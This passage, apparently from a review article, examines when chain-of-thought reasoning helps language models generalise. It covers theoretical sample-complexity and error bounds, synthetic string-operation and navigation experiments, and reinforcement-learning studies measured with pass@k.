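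Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, calculate how many examples are needed when both kinds eventually lead to the right answer. They model a solution as a Markov chain, a sequence of states (here, intermediate results) in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A table of these probabilities is called a transition rule, and the examples and the test question follow the same rules.

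Wang and colleagues' idealized model works by counting. With worked examples, it finds which state most often follows each state and chains these choices together. With plain examples, it finds which answer most often follows each starting state. They assume that both methods agree given enough data, which excludes cases like the one in the table above.

How many examples it takes depends on the margin, the gap in probability between the most likely outcome and the runner-up. Leaving out constants, the numbers for T steps and k states are:

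- Plain examples: log(k/η) / (μ Δ_Q²)
- Worked examples, one rule for all steps: log(k/η) / (T π Δ_P²), plus another term that also shrinks like 1/T
- Worked examples, different rules: log(Tk/η) / (q Δ²)

Here η is the permitted probability of failure, and Δ_Q is the smallest margin for the final answer. Δ_P and Δ are the smallest margins for a single step. The frequency of the rarest state is μ at the start, π in the long run and q at the least favourable step. The formula for one rule also assumes that the chain is long enough to move away from its starting distribution.

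Transition alignment means all steps use the same rule, so each worked example provides T observations of it, which gives the factor 1/T. If each step has its own rule, each example provides only one observation of each rule. The remaining benefit depends on whether single steps have a larger margin than the final answer.

The table compares three cases, each with two steps and two states. In the first, both steps keep the current state with 80% probability. The other two use pairs of rules from Wang and colleagues. The last column gives the ratio of worked examples to plain ones, based only on the margins and the pooling of steps.

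| Rules | Step margin | Answer margin | Worked ÷ plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same at both steps | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Different, with clear steps | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Different, with an unclear step | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.96 |

With one rule, worked examples reduce the number by more than four fifths. In the last case they almost double it. One starting state in that case leads to the right intermediate state only 60% of the time but to the right answer 66% of the time, because the next step sometimes corrects a mistake. Learning the unclear step to the intermediate state takes more data than learning the answer directly.

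Alignment might also help when the question shifts. The proof for chains that use the same rule at every step counts visits to a state anywhere in a chain, so a model could learn what follows a state that never starts an example. This isn't possible when each step has its own rule, because the examples show the rule for step 1 only at step 1.

Wang and colleagues tested a language model on artificial two-step problems with 8 to 60 examples. Worked examples helped more when both steps used the same rule. When the rules differed, worked examples gave no advantage at some numbers of examples. The same pattern appeared with questions about, for instance, the third-largest city in the second-largest state. Worked examples helped more when "largest" meant population both times, or area both times, than when the two were mixed. That result is weaker evidence for the theory, since the model could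 recall the rankings instead of counting transitions, and mixed questions may be rarer in its training data.

### New combinations and changed steps

Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, object that Hu and colleagues put complete worked solutions into the pretraining data. In their own theory, each pretraining document follows a single atomic task, such as multiplication, while a test problem uses a sequence of tasks, for instance multiplying and then subtracting. Worked examples have to reveal that sequence. The bound on the error in a response's probability is

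error ≤ pretraining terms + rφ + M · Δ + C · b^{mK}

The response has r tokens, the prompt has m examples, and φ limits how much earlier examples disturb the next token. Any two task sequences that fit the prompt differ in more than K steps. The number b is small if each written step makes its task clear. It is raised to the power mK for worked examples and m for plain ones. With b = 0.5, m = 4 and K = 3, the results are about 0.0002 for worked examples and 0.06 for plain ones.

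The constant C weakens this comparison because it contains a factor of 1/c for every example, where c is the smallest probability of an example's question given its task. If c = 0.001, each additional example multiplies the whole term by 1,000 × 0.5³ = 125, so the bound grows. C can't approach 1 unless c is 1, although Jiao and colleagues describe it as approaching 1 when φ and the ambiguity of the steps vanish.

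The term M · Δ causes a more basic problem by making the bound uninformative for entirely novel compositions, the cases the theory was meant to explain. Δ is the sum of the differences between the test and pretraining probabilities of all task sequences that fit the prompt, and M is at least 1 divided by the prompt's probability at test. If pretraining contained none of the test sequences, Δ is at least the total test probability of the sequences that fit. The prompt can't be more probable than that total, so M · Δ is at least 1. A bound that large rules nothing out, because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. Zhao and colleagues' bound fails for entirely novel compositions in the same way.

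#### The evidence shift

So far, an atomic task produces the same text at test as in pretraining, given the same text before it. Jiao and colleagues also consider an evidence shift, in which the probabilities for the next token may differ by a total variation distance of up to σ. This could cover a different notation for multiplication or another style of argument. In the bound, M · Δ then becomes

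2nφ + 3mM(σ + Δ)

where n is now the maximum length of the text. The extension is more realistic, since a new kind of problem often changes the steps as well as their order. But the added term grows with the number of examples, so each example that helps to identify the tasks also makes this part of the bound worse. That is a property of the bound and doesn't show that additional examples do harm.

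M also makes the bound very sensitive. If a prompt has 100 tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, M is at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. With four examples, σ would have to be below about 10⁻³¹ to keep the bound under 1. The extension shows that a small enough change in the steps is harmless for a fixed prompt, but it doesn't give a useful bound for realistic changes.

### Which assumptions can be checked

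| Assumption | Used by | Check on a released model |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the examples doesn't matter | Hu and colleagues (basic version) | Shuffle the examples |
| The right step is the most common one | Li and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | Count steps in the prompt, if they fall into clear categories |
| All steps share one rule | Wang and colleagues (for the 1/T saving) | Compare the steps, which is easy for artificial tasks and hard for prose |
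| Attention goes to matching steps | Li and colleagues (proved for their trained model) | Measure attention, if the weights are public |
| Pretraining covered the task, symbols or combination | Hu and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Jiao and colleagues | Requires the pretraining data |

Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues in which shuffling showed that GPT-3.5 violated a condition that every Bayesian predictor of this kind must satisfy. Hu and colleagues reply that their theorem concerns models pretrained on data of the assumed form, and that commercial models may not have been trained this way. This is a fair defence, but it also means that the theorem's guarantees may not apply to commercial models.

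A user can check most of the conditions on the prompt, but usually can't check κ, Δ or the overlap between old and new symbols, which describe the distance from pretraining. Plotting the error against the number of examples gives only indirect evidence about these. If the error levels off above zero, the cause may be a skill missing from pretraining, an unusual question, or a model that doesn't combine examples in the way the proofs assume.

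## Experiments with fully known training data

The proofs so far give conditions under which written steps carry over to new problems. Researchers can check whether trained models behave accordingly by using artificial tasks, where they write every training problem and so know exactly what is new in the test. The results seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, models solved every familiar problem but almost none that combined the same two operations in a new way. In another, a model trained on chains of three operations solved most chains of nine.

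Some of the studies below fine-tuned pretrained models, whose earlier training data remain unknown.

### Two operations on strings of letters

Zhao and colleagues call the environment for their letter-string experiments DataAlchemy. Its main operations, introduced earlier, are encode (each letter moves 13 places on in the alphabet) and cycle (the first letter moves to the end). A question consists of a string and the operations to apply. The model writes the string after the first operation, along with the operation still to come, and then gives the answer. For the string APPLE:

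| Order | After the first operation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Encode, then cycle | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| Cycle, then encode | PPLEA | CCYRN |

The answers agree because the operations commute. Encode changes a letter the same way wherever it stands, and cycle moves letters regardless of what they are. This explains the earlier case in which every answer was right but every trace was wrong. Encoding twice shifts each letter by 26 places, which returns the original string, so a model trained only on encode-then-encode could copy its answer from the question.

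The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. Most of the paper's examples use strings of four letters, of which there are 456,976. The table gives the share of responses in which both the trace and the answer were correct. It also gives the edit distance between a response and the correct one, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Test | In training | At test | Fully correct | Edit distance |
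|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | encode–encode | encode–encode | 100% | 0 |
| Novel composition | the three other combinations | cycle–cycle | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| One new operation | encode–encode | encode–cycle | 0% | 0.17 |
| Only new operations | encode–encode | cycle–cycle | 0% | 0.30 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that CoT becomes less effective as the test moves away from the training data. But the share of correct responses drops to practically zero at the first change. Only the edit distance and a similar partial score change gradually, and they mainly reflect how many symbols a wrong response happens to share with the right one. The tests with new operations also provide little evidence about reasoning, since a model trained without the cycle operation has no information about what that operation does. The argument therefore depends on the tests of novel composition.

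A model that always applied the wrong second operation would also score 0.01%, so this score is not evidence of even slight success. Zhao and colleagues trace the correct answers to strings like ANAN, which both operations turn into NANA. Among four-letter strings, this happens only if the letters alternate between two that are 13 places apart in the alphabet. There are 26 such strings, or 0.006% of the total, which rounds to 0.01%.

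The failure is so regular because a wrong rule also fits the training data, as it did with the leaky parity inputs. When cycle–cycle is the missing combination, every training example that starts with cycle continues with encode, so the rule "after cycle, encode" fits these examples just as well as the rule "apply the operation named in the question". In one of the paper's examples, a model trained only on encode-then-cycle was asked to encode HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then named cycle as the remaining operation and answered HFCU. The model carried out both operations correctly but chose the wrong second one.

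Zhao and colleagues added a third operation, which reverses the string, to rule out answers that are correct only because the order of operations doesn't matter. Cycling APPL and then reversing it gives ALPP, while reversing it first gives PPAL. Models trained on one order produced no correct traces or answers on the other.

When training included three of the four combinations of cycle and reverse, models gave fully correct responses to 6.66% of cycle–cycle questions and 9.19% of reverse–reverse questions. These rates are hundreds of times higher than 0.01%, though Zhao and colleagues call the performance extremely poor. Coincidence explains only part of it, since cycle and reverse give the same result on a four-letter string when its second and fourth letters match, which is true of about 3.8% of random strings. The models may therefore have carried out the missing combination in some cases.

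#### Other lengths and altered questions

Models trained on strings of four letters got nothing right on strings of two, three, five or six. Asked to encode and then cycle IGLLQ, one model answered with the four letters TYYV instead of TYYDV. Again, the simple rule of always answering with four letters fits the training data perfectly. Padding all training texts to the same maximum length didn't help, but joining examples and cutting the result into segments did. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider range of lengths the model then saw. In Zhou and colleagues' counting experiments, models also failed on longer sequences when all training sequences were the same length.

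Models trained on problems with a fixed number of operations also failed when that number changed, even when it was smaller. A model trained to encode twice was asked to encode AABD once, which gives NNOQ. It wrote a longer string that ended in NNOQ and then answered AABD, the result of encoding twice. Difficulty can't explain this error, because one operation is easier than two. The model had learned how many steps a response has and kept to that number.

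For the format test, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in familiar questions. Insertions did the most harm, and changes to the letters or the names of operations mattered more than changes elsewhere. This test is harder to interpret because a letter replaced by noise cannot be recovered, so part of the lost accuracy probably comes from missing information rather than an unfamiliar format.

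#### Repair with very few examples

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a small amount of data from the missing combinations. A share of 0.00015 was generally enough for the models to generalize quickly. That is about 69 examples if the share is of all four-letter strings.

They describe such fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. The result for novel compositions can also be read more favourably. Sixty-nine examples can't supply the answers for more than 450,000 other strings, so the model must have applied something general to them. The simplest explanation is that it could already carry out each operation on any string and lacked only examples showing when to do so. Problems with new arrangements of letters were harder to fix, and accuracy stayed at its lowest level when the test strings were three edits away from the training strings.

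### Five operations and longer chains

Liang and colleagues reached much better results with a similar task, Atom-Task. Its strings consist of six Greek letters, and there are five operations:

- Reverse the string.
- Substitute letters in fixed pairs (α and β, γ and δ, ε and ω).
- Duplicate each letter.
- Deduplicate, which removes consecutive repeats.
- Rotate, which moves the first letter to the end.

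For example, applied in sequence to αγ, duplicate gives ααγγ, reverse gives γγαα, and substitute gives δδββ. As in DataAlchemy, each step of the trace contains the current string and the remaining operations. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on such problems and tested it on chains of three to nine operations.

| Training | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT, one-step problems | 91.80% | 63.13% | 36.27% | 22.27% |
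| CoT, three-step problems | 99.33% | 95.73% | 88.87% | 79.27% |
| CoT, three- and five-step problems | 100.00% | 97.87% | 94.00% | 90.40% |
| Direct answering, three-step problems | 75.87% | 30.20% | 11.00% | 5.13% |

The three CoT models were each trained on roughly 5,000 operations. The one-step model was trained on 5,000 separate problems, and the three-step model on 1,666 chains. The difference between 22.27% and 79.27% at nine steps therefore came from training on operations in sequence, not from training on more of them. Even a tenth of the three-step data, about 167 chains, was enough to reach 58.73% at seven steps.

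A single worked example in the prompt also raised accuracy at seven steps, from 82.53% to 88.87%. The main scores for three-step training match those for prompts with one example.

Longer chains are only partly new, because most groups of three consecutive operations in a nine-step problem could have occurred in training. Liang and colleagues tested novel compositions more directly by leaving one operation out of all multi-step training chains, so that the model saw it only in one-step problems. On nine-step problems, accuracy ranged from 66.73% when the omitted operation was duplicate to 87.13% when it was reverse. With direct answering, accuracy was 3.40% when duplicate was omitted.

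Some test chains don't contain the missing operation, duplicate. If each step uses one of the five operations at random, about 13% of nine-step chains lack it. Even if the model solved all of those, it must have solved at least 62% of the chains that did include duplicate. In DataAlchemy, the corresponding figure for combinations of encode and cycle was practically zero.

Traces without the full state did worse on long chains. Averaged over the runs that left out an operation, accuracy fell from 85.37% to 67.56% at seven steps, but by only about one percentage point at three steps and two at five. With a short list, the model can easily find its place by looking back at the question, but on longer chains it has to keep count of the operations it has already performed.

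Errors in the training traces did little harm. Liang and colleagues altered or deleted two of the four parts of each step in a random 20% of the steps. After three-step training, accuracy at seven steps was still 90.73%. This fits the analysis of parity, where the right step still had more support than any wrong one despite scattered errors.

#### Why long chains fail more often than expected

If every step succeeded independently with the same probability, accuracy on three-step problems would determine accuracy at every other length. One-step training gave 91.80% accuracy on three-step problems, which would mean about 97.2% per step. That rate predicts 77% accuracy (0.918³) on nine-step problems, but the observed accuracy was 22.27%.

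| Steps | One-step training: predicted | Observed | Three-step training: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 63% | 99% | 96% |
| 7 | 82% | 36% | 98% | 89% |
| 9 | 77% | 22% | 98% | 79% |

Differences in difficulty between problems do not explain the shortfall. They would make accuracy fall more slowly than predicted, because the model would keep solving the easy problems as the number of steps grew. If it never failed on half the problems and solved 83.6% of the others at three steps, its overall accuracy would again be 91.8%, and at nine steps it would still be 79%.

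Steps in long chains must therefore fail more often than steps in short ones. After one-step training, accuracy fell from three steps to five as if each added step succeeded 83% of the time, and from five to seven as if each succeeded 76% of the time.

This means the steps themselves had shifted, not only their combination. A model trained on one-step problems has never seen a list with eight operations still to come, and in its training examples the answer always follows the first step. Later steps may also have to process strings longer than any in training, because three duplications without a deduplication make a string eight times as long. Accuracy on whole chains can't separate these causes. Counting errors at each step would help, because the list of operations is longest at the start, while duplication has its largest effects later.

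As discussed earlier for Liang and colleagues' bound, a longer list does no harm if the model ignores the operations further down. One-step training doesn't teach the model to ignore them, because its lists have no further operations. Three-step training can, although the gap between 98% and 79% at nine steps shows that the shift didn't disappear.

### Leaving steps out of the trace

In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how detailed the steps have to be by comparing complete traces with traces that had gaps. One of their tasks is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence, the longest series of increasing numbers you can pick from a sequence without changing their order. For 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, the answer is 3, for instance from 3, 4, 5. A trace can work this out by finding the length of the longest increasing subsequence that ends at each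 number, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3. Each step compares the current number with earlier ones and adds 1 to the best result among those that are smaller, however long the sequence is.

Another task is to count the paths to a position when some positions are blocked and each move covers one, two or three positions. For both tasks, Wang and colleagues trained six-layer transformers from scratch. They also fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, to recover equations from examples and then calculate with them.

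| Task | Direct, familiar | Direct, shifted | CoT, familiar | CoT, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path counting | 83% | 21% | 100% | 81% |
| Increasing subsequence | 97% | 14% | 99.5% | 75% |
| Equations, smaller gain | 49% | 13% | 95% | 91% |
| Equations, larger gain | 39% | 2% | 100% | 96% |

The scoring was stricter for CoT, because the intermediate results had to be right as well as the answer. Direct answering still got only about 30% of shifted problems right when the training data was increased to 10 million examples, though it was nearly perfect on familiar ones.

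The shift was mild in that the test lengths, though new, fell between the training lengths. Models trained on lengths 4 and 16 for the subsequence task were tested on length 10, and models trained on lengths 20 and 40 for path counting were tested on length 30. These results therefore show that models can handle new lengths within the training range, but not that they can handle lengths beyond it.

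Wang and colleagues varied the level of detail in training traces by keeping each step with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%. The more steps they kept, the better the models did on shifted problems. With only 1,000 to 10,000 training examples, models trained on complete traces reached 55% to 75% accuracy on shifted problems, while those trained on incomplete traces stayed below 40%.

They interpret this as a benefit of finer-grained steps, but random gaps differ from coarser steps. If the traces consistently skipped every second result, the model could learn a somewhat larger step and repeat it. With random gaps, the next line may be one, two or five steps ahead, and the model has no way to predict which. The experiment is therefore good evidence against incomplete traces but weaker evidence about how large a regular step should be.

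Wang and colleagues also compared traces that restated the conditions for each subtask with traces that didn't. On one set of equation problems, restating the conditions raised accuracy on shifted problems from 13% to 95%. Accuracy on the training problems also rose, from 44% to 97%. Because restating the conditions made the task itself learnable, this comparison doesn't isolate its effect on transfer.

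### The same route written in different ways

The same solution can be written as a trace in many formats, and the format can matter more than whether there is a trace at all. In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) studied this with a game where the player must cross a grid to reach a treasure without stepping into a hole. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts text and images, on 1,000 maps ranging from 3×3 to 6×6 cells.

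The table gives results for models that received the map as a list of coordinates. The larger maps ranged from 7×7 to 10×10 cells, with the start and the treasure at least six rows or columns apart, farther than in any training map. For the last column, Neuhaus and colleagues placed the training maps inside 10×10 grids, so only the distance was new at test time.

| Steps in the trace | Familiar sizes | Larger maps | Same size, longer distance |
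|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 7% | 0% |
| Description of each decision | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Coordinates after each move | 93% | 75% | 36% |
| Coordinates and description | 95% | 83% | 55% |
| Search with the A* algorithm | 98% | 74% | 62% |

On familiar sizes, the formats were within 11 percentage points of one another. On shifted maps, a description of each decision was practically no better than no trace, whereas coordinates helped a lot. A typical description gives the direction of the treasure, any hole in the way, and the chosen move. Coordinates also record where the player is after each move, so the model can start the next step from the latest position instead of working it out from all the earlier moves. Neuhaus and colleagues conjecture that the coordinates help the model keep track of its progress, while the description helps it choose the next move.

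But a complete state isn't sufficient. Models that received the map as a drawn grid and redrew it after each move reached only 19% on the larger maps, or 41% with descriptions added. This is probably because the position above the player is a full row earlier in the text, and rows are longer on larger maps. With coordinates, moving up always means subtracting 1 from the row number. The less successful of Kraus and colleagues' parity formats also requires the model to look back over a distance that grows with the problem.

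The A* trace records a systematic search, including which cells the model has explored and which it has yet to explore. The search always finds a path if one exists and the steps are carried out correctly, but the model didn't carry them out reliably on winding routes, which were rare in the training data. Even on familiar map sizes, accuracy fell to 46% when the shortest route needed at least five turns and to 10% when it needed eight. After further training on 1,000 maps that required moves in all four directions, accuracy on larger maps of this kind rose from 17% to 55%.

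Training on more solutions to the same maps also helped. Most maps have several correct routes, but the standard training set included only one per map. When Neuhaus and colleagues included all the shortest routes, accuracy for coordinates with descriptions rose from 83% to 91% on the larger maps and from 55% to 85% in the test of distance alone. The number of maps stayed at 1,000, but the number of training examples increased, so some of the gain may come from the additional training.

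The training routes had up to 14 moves. The best formats kept some accuracy on routes of up to 15 moves but still failed on longer ones, so much of the success on larger maps came from routes no longer than those in training.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that their scores can't be compared directly, but they do help to rule out some explanations.

| Task | In training | At test | With steps | Direct |
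|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataAlchemy | three combinations of two operations | the missing combination | 0.01% | not tested |
| Atom-Task | many chains of three operations | chains of nine | 79% | 5% |
| Path counting | sequences of 20 and 40 | sequences of 30 | 81% | 21% |
| Map navigation | maps up to 6×6 | larger maps, longer distances | 83% | 7% |

DataAlchemy is the outlier, and the obvious criticism is that a model with 62,000 parameters is a poor stand-in for a released system. Zhao and colleagues respond with results from models of up to 3 billion parameters, which failed in the same ways, and from two pretrained models fine-tuned on the same tasks. LLaMA3-8B solved 8.52% of the novel compositions and Qwen3-14B solved 0.01%. Both solved every familiar problem with two operations, but neither solved any with one. With three operations, LLaMA3-8B solved none and Qwen3-14B solved 0.26%.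 Noise in only 5% of a question's tokens reduced accuracy from 100% to 32% for LLaMA3-8B and 10% for Qwen3-14B.

Model size alone does not seem to explain these results. A model with 14 billion parameters failed at DataAlchemy, while one with 4 billion did well on Atom-Task and six-layer transformers did well at path counting. But Zhao and colleagues concede that strings of letters lack the richness and ambiguity of natural language, and that failures in realistic settings may be subtler and depend more on the task.

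Pretraining doesn't explain the difference either. The path-counting models transferred without it, and two DataAlchemy models failed to transfer despite extensive pretraining. It probably did help Qwen3-4B learn the five operations from so few examples.

The content of the state doesn't explain DataAlchemy's results either. Its traces contain the current string and the remaining operation, which is all the next step requires. In Atom-Task, by contrast, removing information from the trace lowered accuracy, and accuracy on the maps was poor when the traces left out positions.

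That leaves the variety of the training problems as the most plausible explanation. Two operations allow only four two-step combinations, and DataAlchemy's models were trained on one or three of them. Five operations allow 125 chains of three, so the 1,666 chains in Atom-Task could cover most of them many times. A rule such as "after cycle, encode" then fails on many training examples, and the rule that works on all of them is to apply the next operation on the list. Similarly, a model trained only on four-letter strings can always answer with four letters, but a fixed length doesn't work when the training data includes sequences of 20 and 40.

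The amount of fine-tuning may have made the difference larger. Zhao and colleagues trained the pretrained models for 24,000 updates with 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples, all from a few combinations. Liang and colleagues' three-step training went through 1,666 chains three times, or about 5,000 examples. Long training on narrow data can erase skills that a model already had. In the map study, Qwen3.5-2B solved 64% of the 10×10 maps with longer distances before fine-tuning, 26% after fine-tuning with coordinate traces, and 76% after fine-tuning with A* traces, so the harm also depends on the trace format.

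Neuhaus and colleagues draw a similar contrast with DataAlchemy, noting that their own task allows different formats for the question and the trace, and that some of these lead to substantial transfer. DataAlchemy uses one format throughout. It also has no models trained to answer directly, so it can't show whether the steps helped or hurt. Its results are strong evidence that a model can master two operations and still fail to combine them when its training data favour a simpler rule, but much weaker evidence that CoT in general is limited to familiar combinations.

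The case for variety is an inference from several studies, none of which changed the number of training combinations while keeping the operations, the model and the amount of training fixed. DataAlchemy would suit such an experiment well. Ten operations give 100 combinations of two. Researchers could train separate models on 3, 10, 30 and 90 of them, with the same total number of examples each time, and test every model on the same 10 held-out combinations. Each training set would have to include every operation in both positions, which takes at least ten combinations, so the smallest set would need fewer operations. If accuracy stayed near zero even with 90 combinations, variety would not be the explanation.

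## Training studies on pretrained models

Most models in the previous section learned from example traces. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't provide any traces, so a pretrained model has to find solutions using abilities it already has. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning learned this way transfers better, and about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

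### A strategy that disappears on harder problems

In Pang and Wang's task of finding inputs for a given output, the functions acted on strings of digits and the prompt included their Python code. Every function was many-to-one, and the model had to give several correct inputs. For example, one function replaces each digit with the absolute difference between it and the next digit, using the first digit as the one after the last. For the output 22, the input digits a and b must satisfy |a − b| = 2, so 20, 31 and 42 are all correct.

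Pang and Wang call it derivation when a model works out most digits from such equations in its trace, and enumeration when it guesses whole strings and checks them. As outputs get longer, the work needed for enumeration grows much faster than the work needed for derivation. Another of their functions adds the first and last digits, drops the last digit, and takes each result's remainder after division by 5. For the output 42, the middle digit of the input must be 2 or 7 and the outer digits must add up to 4, 9 or 14. Of the 1,000 three-digit strings, 40 are correct, so guessing takes about 25 attempts. For a nine-digit output, about one string in two million is correct, while derivation needs a few more steps than before.

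They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50,000 problems that had outputs of four to six digits and asked for two inputs each. On similar held-out functions, the trained model scored about 91% and used derivation in 85% of its traces. The harder tests kept the same question format. When problems asked for three to six inputs, the score stayed above 80%. But the model used derivation in fewer than half of its traces on longer outputs, longer outputs that also needed more answers, and new functions that change the length of the string. It scored 6% on the length-changing functions. In most failures, the model kept guessing until it reached the length limit.

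The model could do the task, as the 91% shows, so a weak base model doesn't explain this collapse. Reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task) doesn't explain it either, because the program that checked the inputs removed duplicates and penalized surplus answers, and the successful traces mostly used the intended strategy. However, the evidence for the collapse comes from a single base model, which Pang and Wang chose so that the task would be neither too hard nor too easy. They excluded two others that received the same training: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which reached only 27.1% on the familiar problems, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which reached 97.8% after just 20 updates.

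The change of strategy is also only part of the failure. On the length-changing functions, 48% of traces still used derivation. Even if every success came from those traces, their average accuracy would be at most 12.5%.

### Making guesswork unprofitable

The remedy was to replace half of the training problems with problems on one-to-one functions, such as reversing the string and adding 1 to each digit. Each of these problems has a single correct input, so they resemble the tests less than the original problems do. The table shows three training runs of each kind, scored on the length-changing functions.

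| Run | Score, original | Score, mixed | Derivation, original | Derivation, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6.0% | 25.2% | 48.0% | 91.6% |
| Repeat 1 | 5.7% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 95.1% |
| Repeat 2 | 4.1% | 18.3% | 50.8% | 93.2% |

Pang and Wang explain the effect through the credit that reinforcement learning gives to each token. Let p(s) be the probability that the model reaches a correct solution from state s. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the credit for a token is the change it makes to this probability:

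Δp_t = p(s_{t+1}) − p(s_t)

A derivation step that rules out most candidates raises p a lot, while rejecting one guess hardly changes it. This identity holds for any task with such a reward, so it alone doesn't explain why models learn derivation better from one set of problems than from another.

The success rate of guessing probably does. On the familiar problems, 15% of traces used enumeration, yet the overall score was 91%, so the enumeration traces must have scored at least 40% on average, even if every derivation was perfect. With a one-to-one function on five digits, only one string in 100,000 is correct, so a guess almost never earns a reward. Like the leaky parity inputs, the original problems let a wrong method succeed.

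Variety alone did not have this effect. When Pang and Wang added enough new many-to-one functions to match the number in the mixed training, the model did not improve on the harder tests. This narrows the explanation suggested for DataAlchemy and Atom-Task, since extra variety helps only if it exposes the wrong rule. A shorter length limit in training and extra restrictions on the digits also led the model to derive more often, as expected if they make guessing less successful.

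The model trained on three one-to-one problems for every many-to-one problem used derivation most often, but the model trained on an even mixture scored highest. In a sample of 128 test problems on which the models' results differed, the three-to-one model made execution errors in 32.8%, compared with 24.2% for the even-mixture model. The three-to-one model also sometimes gave fewer answers than the question asked for, because it had trained on fewer problems that required several.

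Pang and Wang also trained a simple classifier to predict the strategy from the model's internal activity. For the original model, the classifier succeeded before the first word of reasoning, which they took as a sign that the model picks a strategy without regard to the problem. That interpretation seems wrong because the model has already processed the prompt by then. The comparison also controlled for the function and the test set, so only the particular problem, such as its target string, could still predict the strategy.

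Without further training, the mixed model averaged 39.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.9% for the original model and 35.1% for the base model. Most of the difference between the two trained models comes from three small contest sets, on which the mixed model solved about seven more problems than the original.

### Changed rules and changed images

Pang and Wang compared two kinds of RLVR data. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They applied each method to the same Llama-3.2-Vision-11B checkpoint, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning, and used the same amount of computation for each.

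In the card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 at test, and the prompt included these values. In a navigation task, the model chose compass directions in training and directions such as "left" at test. Other tests changed only what the model saw, with red cards instead of black ones or other cities instead of New York.

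| Task and shift | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation as text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
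| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

For navigation with new directions, the figures give the share of single moves that were correct.

The pattern is consistent, but the title overstates it. After reinforcement learning, the model still failed 85% of card problems with the new values. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% in navigation was the loss of an existing ability, because the model could already use the new directions. Every supervised example contained a compass direction, so a model that always answers with one fits the data perfectly.

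That rule would have earned full reward in reinforcement learning too, because both methods trained the model on a single set of rules. The difference must therefore come from how each method changes the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes it to training on the model's own outputs, which seems to protect against memorization and forgetting. This is plausible because such training strengthens responses the model already gives, so it should change the model's other behavior less.

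But feedback also contributed. During reinforcement learning, a checker responded to each attempt and the model could revise its answer. On the text version of the card game, Chu and colleagues found a gain of 5.99 percentage points on the new values with ten rounds of checking, but only 0.48 with one.

Reinforcement learning also needed supervised fine-tuning first. Without it, every run on the card game failed because the base model wrote long, unstructured responses from which the checker couldn't extract an answer. But when the model had been fine-tuned too much, reinforcement learning couldn't restore its performance on the new rules. DeepSeek-R1-Zero didn't need fine-tuning first, and Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to its base model.

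Training on supervised traces doesn't always lead to memorization, as Atom-Task showed with nine-step chains. Chu and colleagues' supervised data never varied the rule, so the model could fit the data without using the rule stated in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning on several card values or sets of directions would show how much of the damage came from the method and how much from the narrow data.

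### Many attempts at the same problem

A higher score after RLVR can mean that the model solves new problems, or that it more often solves problems it previously solved only now and then. To separate the two, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If n attempts at a problem include c correct ones, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

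where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models caught up as k grew and usually overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

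The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B during training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. MATH500 tests performance under distribution shift because it comes from a different collection.

| Updates | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
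| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The improvement in average reliability carried over to MATH500, where pass@1 more than doubled. Some of that gain may have little to do with reasoning, because the base model got no worked examples and base models often wrote badly formatted responses. The range of problems the model could solve at all did not grow, and on Omni-MATH it shrank with longer training.

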